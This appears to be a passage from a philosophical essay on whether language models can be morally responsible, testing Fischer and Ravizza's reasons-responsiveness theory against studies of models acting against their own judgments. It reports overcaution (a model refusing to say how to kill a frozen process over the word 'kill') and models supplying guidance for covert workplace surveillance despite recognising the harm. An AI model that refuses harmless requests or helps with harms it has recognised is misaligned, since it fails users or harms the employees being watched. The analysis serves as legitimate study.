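For OLMo-3 on the selected scenarios, a was 44 per cent, j was 26, a′ was 28 and j′ was 16. These rounded figures give an E of about 6 points. The unrounded figures give 5.4, with a confidence interval from 2.1 to 8.6.

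A model with unstable judgments about what is right would also appear to act against them, and rewording the question changed OLMo-3's preferred option in 30 per cent of scenarios. But when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the scenarios where the model gave the same answer to four different wordings, E rose to 7.9 points. The gap was largest where the model's judgments were most stable, so instability probably doesn't explain it.

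The gap also depends on post-training. Reblitz-Richardson measured E for five models on a wider set of 586 scenarios, which were not selected by any model's behaviour. This time the models gave both their judgements and their actions as single letters. To check that the test could detect a large gap, Reblitz-Richardson then used a system prompt to instruct each model to take the norm-breaking option.

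| Model | Who did the post-training | E, in points (95% interval) | Shift when ordered, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Ai2 | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.9) | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6) | 61.5 |
| Tulu 3 | Ai2 | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | −0.8 (−2.3 to 0.9) | 51.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | OpenAI | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.8) | 50.1 |

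Meta and Ai2 started from the same Llama-3.1 weights, yet only Meta's model shows a gap. The difference must come from post-training, but the experiment doesn't show which part. Ai2's model, Tulu 3, had no detectable gap even after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. OLMo-3 already had a gap at that stage, and later training changed it little. Training on pairs of better and worse answers made OLMo-3 slightly more inclined to choose the advantageous option when acting, but this happened even when nothing was at stake.

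These gaps are small when averaged over all the scenarios, but larger in the scenarios that tempted each model most. After correction for selecting those scenarios, the gap was about 7 points for OLMo-3 and 14 for Llama, while Tulu 3 and GPT-OSS-20B still showed no gap and the result for Qwen was unclear. Direct orders had a far greater effect than temptation on every model. This matters for case 1, where the manager asks for the design without anyone offering the model anything.

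### What thinking first changes

Reblitz-Richardson also asked the two models with a gap to reason about what was at stake before choosing, and compared this with asking them to restate the situation in detail. Reasoning lowered the probability that Llama would choose the norm-breaking option by 35 points, from roughly 50 per cent to 15. Even 64 tokens of reasoning lowered it by about 20 points. The effect in OLMo-3 was about 8 points, though it rarely finished reasoning within the 512-token limit. A restatement that began by naming the norm produced about a third of OLMo-3's improvement.

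These results are better evidence that a model can act on a reason than its good behaviour without pressure is, since even an addict leaves the drug alone when he has no craving. Here the pressure remained, and a little reasoning made Llama much less likely to give in to it.

One could object that choosing at once and choosing after reflection are different mechanisms, so success at one is no evidence about the other. We don't usually accept "I didn't think" as an excuse from someone who could have thought. But when the model had to reply with a single letter, it couldn't write out any reasoning, so it was more like someone who must answer before he has time to think. If the model in case 1 was free to reason before it designed the system, it has less of an excuse.

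However, more reasoning would not necessarily have helped the employees. In most of the original scenarios, following the norm is also the less harmful choice, so Reblitz-Richardson tested 264 others in which following it causes more harm. In these, following a written approval procedure lets a loss fall on someone absent, while openly departing from it prevents the loss. GPT-OSS-20B openly departed from the procedure to prevent the loss in 140 of 258 scenarios when it answered at once, but in only 65 after reasoning. Reasoning also moved OLMo-3 towards following the procedure. It mostly moved Llama towards contacting the approver, which respects the procedure but comes too late to prevent the loss.

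A model that acts on a rule is still reacting to a reason, and Fischer and Ravizza don't require that reason to be moral. But if reasoning mainly makes a model more attentive to stated rules, it may do little in case 1, where the manager hasn't mentioned any. These results also come from small models (four of the five have 7 or 8 billion weights) choosing between fixed options.

### Trafficking and surveillance

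Case 1 is a request for help, which models may treat differently from a multiple-choice question. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested such requests on five open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download): Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 32B. The study covered seven areas, with 20 scenarios in each and two versions of every scenario. The analytical version asked the model to identify a harm, analyse the violations and recommend protections. The operational version asked for help committing the harm and avoiding detection. Each model answered each version three times.

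Another copy of Gemma 3 27B scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they identified the harm and for how much harmful guidance they gave. Bugaud counted a model as giving harmful guidance if it scored at least 3 for guidance. A model showed what Bugaud calls "hypocrisy" in a scenario if it also scored at least 4 for identifying the harm in the analytical version. Each area had 100 model-scenario pairs, from five models and 20 scenarios.

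| Area | Operational answers with harmful guidance (%) | Pairs with harm identified and guidance given (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficking | 14.7 | 4 |
| Corruption | 21.7 | 13 |
| Environmental crime | 24.7 | 14 |
| Elections | 25.0 | 14 |
| Labour | 49.7 | 39 |
| Science fraud | 69.7 | 53 |
| Surveillance | 85.7 | 79 |

The last column gives shares of all 100 pairs, including any in which the model had failed to identify the harm. This makes little difference for surveillance, where the model must have given guidance in at least 79 per cent of the pairs in which it did identify the harm. The 4 per cent for trafficking doesn't by itself support Bugaud's conclusion that models almost never help with trafficking when they recognise it. Models gave guidance in 14.7 per cent of their trafficking answers, so some of that guidance may have come in scenarios where they hadn't clearly identified the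 harm, which would be a failure of receptivity. Alternatively, the difference between the two figures may come from how Bugaud combined the three answers for each pair.

Case 1 falls in the part of the study where the models did worst. Among the surveillance scenarios, they gave guidance most often on workplace surveillance, at 93.3 per cent. The rate varied even more across the labour scenarios, from zero for exploiting migrants to 84.4 per cent for monitoring workers.

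Wording may explain some of this. The surveillance requests tended to use engineering language, while the trafficking requests mostly named the crime plainly. Bugaud also notes that the areas with the least guidance have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies, while science fraud and surveillance mostly don't. A model might therefore be reacting to illegality, to familiar words or to what its training covered, and this study can't separate these explanations.

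In the analytical version, the models were also told that there was a harm to find, and they weren't asked whether they should help bring it about. A model could regard workplace surveillance as harmful but not think the harm was a sufficient reason to refuse. It would then be weighing the reason wrongly rather than acting against its own judgment. Adding a question about whether an assistant should provide the design would help distinguish these cases.

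No human checked the scores. Llama 3.3 rescored 140 answers and agreed closely with Gemma on which ones gave harmful guidance, but both models could make the same mistakes, and Gemma was also one of the models under test. If only scores of 4 or 5 counted, the rate of harmful guidance would fall from 85.7 to 56.7 per cent for surveillance and from 14.7 to 1.7 per cent for trafficking, though the rate for surveillance would still be far higher. Bugaud ran compressed versions of the models without a system prompt, so the same models might behave differently in a commercial service.

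Newer commercial models did much better. Bugaud gave the same scenarios to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, and to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, through the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. None gave harmful guidance on trafficking. GPT-4.1 gave harmful guidance on surveillance in 35 per cent of answers, Sonnet in 6.7, GPT-5.2 in 3.8, Opus in 1.7 and Haiku in none. Copilot's instructions and filters may explain part of the improvement, since the test covered the whole product.

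Bugaud says that the gap between knowledge and action "reappears strongly" in these models, because they engaged with the analytical requests more often than they complied with the operational ones, and because Opus discussed harms but consistently refused to help with them. But we would expect the same behaviour from a model that acts on the reasons it recognises. The 79 per cent figure therefore applies only to the five open-weight models, all of which date from 2024 or 2025.

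Even Claude Opus 4.7 dates from April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. A low rate of harmful answers from a newer model would be encouraging, but researchers would also have to ask the model for its judgment in the same scenarios to find out whether it acts on that judgment.

### Who should get the kidney?

A model's choice can differ from its judgment without the model failing to act on a reason. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave models scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while patient B has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. They tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. Seven of these ran both with and without written reasoning, which made 19 configurations.

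On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated patient B's responsibility for the unhealthy behaviour at 4.43 on average, almost the same as the 4.42 given by human participants in an earlier study. But 67.6 per cent of the people would have given the kidney to patient A, while the models chose A 9.4 per cent of the time with written reasoning and 24.7 per cent without it. Most models nearly always chose to decide at random.

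Hosseini and colleagues say that the models are consistent but have a different view of fairness. This fits their results much better than their other description of the behaviour, as a deficit in translating knowledge into action. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models gave an average of 5.6 to the statement that deciding on the basis of B's behaviour would be unfair, while people gave it 3.9. In most of the reasoning traces where a model rated B highly responsible but chose at random, it acknowledged B's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment.

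A doctor may likewise think that a skier was reckless and still treat his broken leg when his turn comes. An agent fails in reactivity only if it recognises a sufficient reason to act differently, and these models apparently didn't regard B's responsibility as one. If they are wrong about fairness, they have failed to recognise the strength of a reason, which is a failure of receptivity. It's far from clear that they are wrong, since there is no consensus that patients' past behaviour should affect who gets an organ.

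Two further results support this interpretation. First, models without written reasoning gave the kidney to A in 37.4 per cent of cases when B had known about the risks, but in only 12.6 per cent when B had no easy way to know. So responsibility can influence what these models choose. Second, written reasoning made most models hold B more responsible without making them any more willing to favour A. If choosing at random were a kind of weakness, we might expect reflection to reduce it, as reflection reduced norm-breaking in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment.

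### Is reactivity all of a piece?

When a model really does fail to act on a reason it recognises as sufficient, we still have to decide whether it could have acted on it. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, it could have if it can react to at least one sufficient reason, because reactivity is "all of a piece". Todd and Tognazzini point out that this rules out local deficiencies in reactivity. The account allows Tony to miss one reason while recognising others, but it doesn't allow anyone to be able to act on only some of the reasons they recognise.

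In 2000, Mele objected to Fischer and Ravizza's theory with the case of Fred, who would leave his house if it were on fire but couldn't leave it for his daughter's wedding. Fred isn't to blame for his phobia, and his family had spent years offering him incentives to go out. If only something as frightening as a fire would move him, the fact that he would flee one seems to be weak evidence that he could have gone to the wedding. Mele adds that we can usually think of some reason drastic enough to move even a person with an extreme phobia or addiction, so on this theory very few such people would lack control.

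Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred's mechanism, unlike that of someone with irresistible urges, could have responded even to the wedding. They also suggest that the size of the incentive he needed could help explain why he isn't blameworthy. Fred does seem different from someone whom nothing could move, but that difference doesn't explain why being able to leave for a fire would mean he could also leave for a wedding.

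McKenna pressed a similar objection in 2005. He suggests that Fischer and Ravizza could require more reactivity than they do, though still less reactivity than receptivity. How much more is hard to say. His own proposal resembles one by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, who keeps the reason the same and varies the agent's background beliefs. In Fred's case, we would ask whether he would have gone to the wedding if he had believed, say, that the streets would be empty. The answer would be much better evidence about the wedding than what he would do in a fire.

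Fischer later said that he could accept a stronger condition, under which Fred would not be responsible. He describes "spheres of responsiveness" around the actual situation, and reactions in the outer spheres may not count. He leaves the boundary open, admitting that it may be difficult to draw. He still claims that reactivity is all of a piece, but says that someone who can react to any reason may find it very difficult to do so in a particular situation, and that this difficulty could be enough to remove responsibility. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) addresses the same problem by distinguishing weakly from strongly sufficient reasons for acting.

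### What refusing to help traffickers proves

The two views lead to different conclusions about the models in Bugaud's study. The 4 and 79 per cent figures combine five models, but reactivity is a property of a single mechanism, so we should look at one model. Gemma 3 gave harmful guidance in 8 per cent of its answers on trafficking and 93 per cent of those on surveillance. Suppose that in at least one trafficking scenario it recognised what would happen to the victims and refused for that reason.

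If an agent that can react to one sufficient reason to act differently can react to any such reason, that refusal shows that Gemma could also have refused to help with surveillance, as long as the same kind of mechanism was operating. When it recognised a sufficient reason to refuse and helped anyway, it was like the shoplifter, who could have done better but didn't. How often this happened doesn't affect whether it had control.

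For Mele and McKenna, Gemma's refusal of the trafficking request doesn't show that it could have refused the surveillance requests. Trafficking is a much graver wrong than surveillance, so it gives a much stronger reason to refuse, roughly as the fire gives a stronger reason to act than the wedding does. Gemma may be able to act on the stronger reason but not the weaker one. We would need evidence from situations closer to the surveillance requests.

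Some of the models provide such evidence. Llama 3.3 gave guidance in 52 per cent of its surveillance answers and withheld it in the rest. If it withheld guidance more often where the reasons against helping were stronger, and not just by chance in sampling, this would show that it can act on reasons of the relevant kind. Mistral Nemo gave guidance in all 60 of its surveillance answers but in only 27 per cent of its trafficking answers. Fischer and Ravizza could still say that it was able to refuse to help with surveillance. Their critics could reply that nothing in its answers suggests that it was.

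On the critics' view, a model that always helps with harmful requests may have a better excuse than one that helps half the time. Similarly, an addict who gives in every time because he can't resist has a better excuse than someone who could resist but often doesn't try.

The critics' view also seems more plausible for language models than Fischer and Ravizza's. We tend to think a person has a single will that is stronger or weaker across many parts of life. But developers teach models to refuse partly by giving them examples of particular kinds of request. A model could learn from these examples to refuse requests about trafficking without acquiring any general ability to act on what it judges right. Bugaud's results are consistent with this, since the area of the request explained 36 per cent of the variation in harmful guidance and the choice of model only 15 per cent.

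For case 1, the most useful test would keep the employees' rights as the reason against the design but change the circumstances. We could ask the model to consider the employees before it starts, or have the manager say that he would accept a refusal. If the model then refused because of their rights, it would have been close to acting on that reason in the original conversation, and even the critics could compare it to the shoplifter. If it refused only when the manager planned to have the union supporters beaten up, it would look much more like Fred.

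## Is detecting harm the same as recognising a moral reason?

Detecting harm differs from recognising a moral reason, because a system can detect that an action is harmful without treating the harm as a reason not to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether language models do more than detect harm. Some argue that no model could, either because it only follows statistical patterns or because it feels nothing. Others reply that neither would rule this out, because recognising a reason depends on what a system can do with that reason.

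*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) illustrates the difference with Aleks, who can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slow way that would injure nobody. If Aleks notices that the injury is morally significant, he has what Semler calls sensitivity to ethical considerations. He recognises a moral reason only if he also counts the injury against taking the quick way. Someone else might know that causing pain is wrong but often fail to notice that a person is in pain because he is bad at reading faces.

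A machine can be much less sensitive than Aleks. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that steers around people. It detects something that matters morally, but it would steer around a chair in the same way.

### Refusing for the right reason

A person acts in accordance with a reason when they do what it supports, but they act for that reason only if it is why they do so. In an example from Semler's thesis, a man keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His silence is in accordance with the moral reason against telling the joke, but he isn't silent for that reason. If the women left, he would presumably tell it.

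Case 3, where the model declines to say how to kill a frozen process, shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone asks the same model how to kill a neighbour, and it refuses again. The second refusal is clearly right, but if the word "kill" led to both refusals, the model got it right by luck, and neither refusal would show even weak reactivity. We could not discover this from the second refusal alone, because we would naturally assume that the model refused because of the danger to the neighbour.

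Semler argues that ChatGPT's refusals at best accord with moral reasons. Its training favoured answers that people ranked highly, so it would have learned to give sexist answers if people had preferred them. She concludes that ChatGPT tracks human preferences, which only sometimes coincide with what is right.

However, this comparison changes the model's training, while Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps the present mechanism and changes the reasons. A woman who never tells cruel jokes might have told them if her parents had laughed at such jokes when she was a child, but it doesn't follow that she now refrains in order to please them. The man with the sexist joke is different because he is seeking approval now. To find out whether a model resembles him, we could keep its weights fixed and tell it that both the user and the company would welcome the joke. If it then told the joke, approval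 probably explained its earlier refusal.

Semler partly anticipates this point. She says that children also learn from praise and scolding but become able to reflect critically on moral principles, and she doubts that systems trained on patterns and human rankings can do the same. This is a better objection, because it concerns what the model can do now. However, some of her evidence is outdated, since it comes from models of 2024 and earlier, which often failed at two-step tasks such as naming the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Models now reason far better, but this doesn't show whether they act on moral principles because they have reflected on them.

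### Commitment and meaning

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Keshet (2026) argues from four premises that language models can't be morally responsible.

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, which means that the agent's acts express commitments it can answer for.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
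3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
5. Therefore, language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a deliberate lie with harm that someone causes during an epileptic seizure. The liar has committed himself to a course of action, and others can ask him to justify it, but the person having the seizure has made no such commitment.

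"Intentionality", in the second premise, means being about something. If you think there is a dog in the yard, your thought is about a dog, and you are mistaken if no dog is there. Keshet calls this intentionality intrinsic, because the thought means something to you. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. A self-attributed action is one you take as your own, as when you admit to breaking a promise you made.

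The conclusion follows from the other three premises without the one about free will. The most contentious of the three is the claim about language models. Keshet supports it with John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding them, and with Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. He thinks models that also process images or sound do little better, because text tends to dominate their answers.

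Keshet also rejects the idea that a model makes choices because it can answer the same request in different ways. He says randomness makes an answer unpredictable but doesn't make the model its author. He is surely right that a random draw is not a choice, but this leaves open whether a model could be an agent for some other reason. If the software always picked the most probable token, there would be no random draw, and we would still have to ask whether the probabilities responded to reasons.

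He argues that the same applies to models that write out their reasoning, because they produce each step by the same process. When a system generates several candidate answers, he says, it usually selects one by likelihood, consistency or some external score. In his view, the system never understands the candidates as competing reasons.

### Do statistical patterns rule out reasons?

Keshet says his account is compatible with Fischer and Ravizza's theory. He thinks models fail even that theory's test, because "statistical correlations" govern what models do and models don't recognise reasons as reasons. This could be a claim about how models acquire their dispositions or about what they can do.

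If it is about training, it doesn't support his conclusion, because a process that came from statistical learning could still pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. Children presumably learn the word "unfair" partly by noticing when other people use it, and many come to recognise unfairness.

Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn by predicting the next token of existing text, and that sampling plays no part until someone uses the model. This describes how developers make a base model but leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has sampled. Reinforcement learning doesn't show that the model learns to recognise reasons, since a refusal can be rewarded whatever led to it. But we can't infer what the finished model can do from the fact that its training began with predicting text.

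If Keshet means that models lack the capacity to recognise reasons, his claim would settle the matter, but it needs evidence about how models behave. A model that followed only superficial patterns should make mistakes when the wording doesn't match the reasons, as in case 3. Some models make such mistakes much more than others, as the experiments on wording and distraction also showed.

A mathematical description of a model's computation does not by itself show that the model lacks intrinsic intentionality. We could in principle describe everything in Aleks's brain as cells firing, without mentioning a bystander, and he might still be taking the slow way because of her. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he needs some further reason to think that the mathematical description of a model excludes it.

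One of his examples does concern a capacity. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking a promise in another, and be unable to reconcile the two answers. That inability would be more serious than arguing both sides, which proves little because debating students do it too. We could test for it by showing the model both answers, asking which it stands by, and checking whether its later advice fits its reply.

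The distinction between training and capacity is central to Sekatskaya's case for the other side. As a functionalist, she thinks mental states such as beliefs are defined by what causes them and how they combine with other states to produce behaviour, whatever they are made of. In her view, critics who dismiss models as text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism that achieves it. If the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world, with concepts such as honesty and risk, a system that has built one understands those concepts in the functional sense.

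Keshet replies that having the same inputs and outputs as a person doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, so a table of ready-made answers wouldn't satisfy them. Keshet could still insist, with Searle, that no arrangement of causes is enough for meaning. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions don't settle that dispute, because they require the agent to recognise reasons, and Keshet could say that only a system with intrinsic intentionality recognises anything.

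Functionalism does offer a way to distinguish a signal of harm from a recognised reason. A signal may have only one effect, as when a smoke detector sets off an alarm, whereas a reason can bear on many decisions. If the model in case 1 treats the employees' rights as a reason, we would expect those rights to influence more than whether it refuses. It might prefer a design that collects less about each employee, or suggest asking for their consent. It might also accept that a credible threat to someone's life could justify some secret monitoring. A signal that only made refusal more likely would not explain these other responses.

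Experiments provide a little evidence that a model's internal representation of harm affects more than refusal. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues identified influenced both whether the model refused a request and whether it said the request could cause harm. But reporting a harm is different from weighing it against other considerations.

Sekatskaya thinks that current models already show some reasons-responsiveness. Developers want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as when a friend asks for your opinion of his mediocre novel. She argues that no fixed procedure could handle all such conversations, so a model has to track what its users want. She asks why a model that can respond to its users' reasons couldn't also respond to its own.

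This conclusion is premature. She relies on weak reasons-responsiveness, the standard that Fischer and Ravizza replaced because it was too easy to meet. Tracking what people want is also different from treating their wants as reasons to help them. A con artist, for example, pays close attention to what his victims want so that he can cheat them.

### Moral zombies

Another objection is that recognising a moral reason requires feelings. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether a being that behaved exactly like a moral person but felt nothing could be a moral agent. She concludes that it could not, and that algorithms can't be moral agents for the same reason. She admits that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but thinks there is too little evidence that they feel anything.

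Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot and not a reason. The robot has no desire to help, and no idea what it is like to have aching arms. She says a reason, for a moral agent, is something that matters to it. She thinks an agent can respond to reasons only if it can feel moved by them.

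Part of Véliz's argument is that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently. Her example is a killer robot, which can't become a pacifist after considering what its actions do. This was reasonable for many of the algorithms she discusses, which select job candidates or play chess, but it fits language models badly. If the user in case 3 explains that the process is a frozen program, a model may well change its answer without anyone reprogramming it. Véliz could reply that the explanation is just another input, but people also have to hear or read a reason before it can persuade them.

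The rest of Véliz's argument concerns feeling. A zombie standing on your foot might step off when you tell it that this hurts. Véliz doubts that it would be responding to the reason you gave, because it has never felt pain. But the zombie may know that people in pain badly want the pain to stop, and that standing on a broken foot would be worse, and it may step off because of these facts. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions don't mention feelings, so to show that the zombie fails them, Véliz would have to show that nobody could recognise pain as a reason without having felt any.

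Véliz also argues that algorithms can follow only proxies for moral reasons, features that usually accompany what matters. A programmer might tell an algorithm to avoid making people cry, as a proxy for avoiding suffering. The algorithm would then wrongly avoid vaccinating children, because injections make them cry. The programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but would miss other exceptions. If the model in case 3 reacts to the word "kill", it is following such a proxy.

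We can test the objection about proxies without knowing whether a model feels anything. A model that relies on crude proxies will make mistakes in unfamiliar cases. If a model judged such cases well, and its judgments changed when the morally relevant facts changed, it would be harder to argue that it was following only a proxy.

### Rules that nobody can write down

Véliz connects her worry about proxies with the view that morality cannot be codified, meaning reduced to a complete set of rules. In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this view to argue against autonomous weapons, which choose their targets without direct human control. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out their argument that machines cannot exercise moral judgment, because they could do so only if moral judgment were codifiable, and it is not.

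The support cited for the second premise includes John McDowell's 1979 argument that however subtle a code of conduct is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. The first premise is much more doubtful because, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a machine could learn from large sets of examples without anyone stating the principles.

Language models mostly learn in this way. As Sekatskaya explains, engineers write the training procedure, not the model's internal representations or concepts. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that the finished weights are a code, because a computer applies them mechanically. But McDowell was writing about rules that someone might draw up to express a moral outlook, and nobody can read a model's billions of weights as principles. An argument that ruled out every system whose workings we could in principle calculate might also rule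 out human brains.

They also argue, without relying on any claim about codification, that even if autonomous weapons made moral decisions as well as people do, they would not make them for the right reasons, and that this counts against using them. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply, disputes that argument. Philosophical Disquisitions tests the original argument by comparing a soldier with sound moral judgment, who selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, with a machine that has no moral reasons but does so only 5 per cent of the time.

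The machine's lower error rate is an excellent reason to prefer it, but has no bearing on whether the machine deserves credit for the civilians it spares. Similarly, we might prefer a chatbot that refuses every harmful request by relying on crude proxies for harm over a thoughtful one that occasionally gives in, even if only the thoughtful one ever refuses for the sake of the people the request would harm.

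### Recognising reasons without feelings

Semler replies to Véliz and to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. She argues that moral agency requires access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences that feel like something. Access consciousness means only that information is available for processes such as memory and reasoning, whether or not it feels like anything.

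She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three components and argues that none of them requires phenomenal consciousness.

| Component | What it requires | Why Semler thinks it needs no feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ethical considerations | Identifying morally relevant features of a situation | An agent can learn of someone's pain from a report, or identify it from activity in the brain |
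| Recognition of moral reasons as reasons | Counting those features for or against an act | An agent that believes helping is right, and wants to do what is right, can help for that reason |
| Regulative control | Weighing competing reasons and changing decisions to fit them | Feelings often guide people's decisions, but other processes can do this too |

The first two components roughly correspond to receptivity, and the third to reactivity. But Semler asks for more than weak reactivity, and she doesn't use "regulative control" in Fischer's sense of having a genuine alternative.

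Semler thinks Véliz mistakes what usually happens in people for what has to happen. We often feel the force of moral reasons, but we can also decide when we feel nothing, or when our feelings pull equally in both directions. If we learned that someone had made a series of careful moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, Semler says, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also mislead people, as when fear or frustration leads a soldier to act badly. In response to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, Semler points out that if the problem is codifying morality, it concerns how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

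Semler's example of an agent who wants to do what is right assumes that something without feelings can have beliefs and desires. She defends this by arguing that many ordinary beliefs and desires involve no particular feeling. You can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker so that you can write on a whiteboard, without there being anything it is like to do so. This is plausible for beliefs but less clear for desires, because a person's desire for a marker may depend on other things that the person has feelings about. Semler considers this reply but doubts that feelings are part of the desire itself.

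### What moral understanding involves

Semler thinks moral agency also requires moral understanding. Someone could follow a moral rulebook, give every reason the weight listed there, and have no idea why any of it mattered. She describes what is missing using six abilities listed by the philosopher Alison Hills. The table applies them to the system in case 1 and to a landlord who secretly records which tenants want to form an association.

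| Ability | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why something is so | Read an explanation of why the tracking is wrong and answer questions about it |
| Explain it in your own words | Explain why the tracking is wrong to someone who has never worked in an office |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Given only the facts about the tracking, conclude that it is wrong |
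| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Given only the facts about the landlord, conclude that his list is wrong |
| Give the right explanation for the conclusion | Told that the tracking is wrong, point to its effect on the employees rather than its cost |
| Give the right explanation in a similar case | Told that the landlord's list is wrong, point to its effect on the tenants |

None of these abilities obviously requires feelings. In her thesis, Semler concluded that language models only seemed to have them, and that models were weakest on the last three. One study she cites found that models often abandoned correct answers when users raised invalid objections. Newer models would probably do much better on the tests in the table. But a model could pass them all and still build the tracking system, because Hills's list covers understanding a reason, not acting for it.

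Véliz accepts that we can sympathise with pains we have never had, such as those of childbirth, but she thinks we need some experience of pleasure and pain to do so. Semler answers that our own experience helps less than we suppose. Someone who has been sad doesn't necessarily understand depression, and we can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even if we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

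These examples show that understanding can extend well beyond a person's own experience, but everyone in them has felt something, so they don't show that a being with no experience could have it. Semler acknowledges this, and says her claim is partly speculative because no such being with moral understanding exists. She thinks her opponents now have to explain why only experience could provide what is missing. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether such a being is possible.

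Semler argues only that a moral agent without consciousness is possible, not that current models are moral agents. In her article, she excludes simple chatbots and predicts that genuine artificial moral agents are a long way off. In her thesis, she argues that existing systems lack the beliefs, desires and intentions needed for action, and that their responsiveness to moral reasons is rudimentary at best.

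### How far is a model like a psychopath?

Psychopaths seem to be the closest human comparison. They can discuss moral rules and report what other people consider wrong, but they show little guilt or sympathy. They are often good at working out what others feel (cognitive empathy) but tend not to share those feelings (affective empathy). Véliz follows the philosopher Neil Levy in denying that they are full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons.

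On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, whether a psychopath can be responsible for lying depends on what he understands, as it did for the two managers who would stop only to avoid a fine. If he sees nothing against lying except the risk of getting into trouble, he lacks guidance control. But he can be responsible if he sees that the harm to his victim counts against the lie, even though he doesn't care.

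Critics of Véliz's view can say that real psychopaths recognise moral reasons but don't care about them. Semler suggests that psychopaths may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly but lack the motivation to act on them, which would just make them bad moral agents. Even if they are not moral agents, she adds, this may be because they are generally poor at governing their own conduct, rather than because they lack affective empathy.

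The comparison exposes a weakness in Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview. A psychopath who sees no moral reasons could still do well by reporting what other people would count as sufficient reasons. A language model could do this even more easily, because it has learned from so much of other people's moral writing. Fluent answers are therefore weak evidence of receptivity in either of them. The model in case 1 would provide better evidence if it made the design less intrusive for the employees' sake when nobody had mentioned their rights. But not doing so wouldn't show that it failed to recognise the reason, because it might be like the psychopath who recognises the reason but doesn't care.

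The comparison with a psychopath fails when it comes to self-interest. One reason to suspect that a psychopath's deficit is specifically moral is that he responds much more readily to reasons that concern his own profit or safety. The model in case 1 has nothing obvious to gain from designing the tracking system. If it disregards the employees' rights, this looks more like excessive obedience to the manager than selfishness. The model in case 3 is even less like a psychopath, since misplaced caution leads it to refuse a harmless request.

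Véliz accepts that psychopaths also feel pleasure and pain, though she cites evidence that the more callous ones tend to be less sensitive to pain. She claims that moral agency requires the capacity to feel, not that this capacity is enough. If psychopaths fail to grasp moral reasons, then someone can have feelings and still not grasp such reasons. But we can't learn from psychopaths whether something without feelings could grasp them, which is the question we face if language models feel nothing.

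## Can a model respond to being blamed?

A language model can respond to criticism during a conversation, often by apologising and changing its answer. But it usually does not retain the correction after the conversation ends, and some models accept bad objections nearly as readily as good ones. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the response to later criticism hardly matters, because responsibility depends on how the mechanism behind an action would respond to different reasons at the time of acting. Some philosophers think the theory therefore misses what makes blame fair.

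### Looking at one moment or at a record

Vincent (2013), in *Blame, desert and compatibilist capacity*, argues that Fischer's theory can't justify blame, or punishment meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve. On her reading, Fischer blames people for failing to use a capacity they had, and shows they had it by pointing to another possible world in which the same mechanism responds to a sufficient reason. She calls this account of capacity synchronic because it considers a single moment across many possible worlds, and she argues that this kind of capacity can't justify blaming anyone.

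Her own account is diachronic. She says we should ask whether the mechanism responds to reasons often enough over a span of time in the actual world. She intends this to replace only one part of Fischer's theory.

Fred's case shows why someone might prefer her test. He passes Fischer and Ravizza's test because he would leave his house if it caught fire, but it never has. His ten years indoors seem a much better guide to whether he could have gone to his daughter's wedding.

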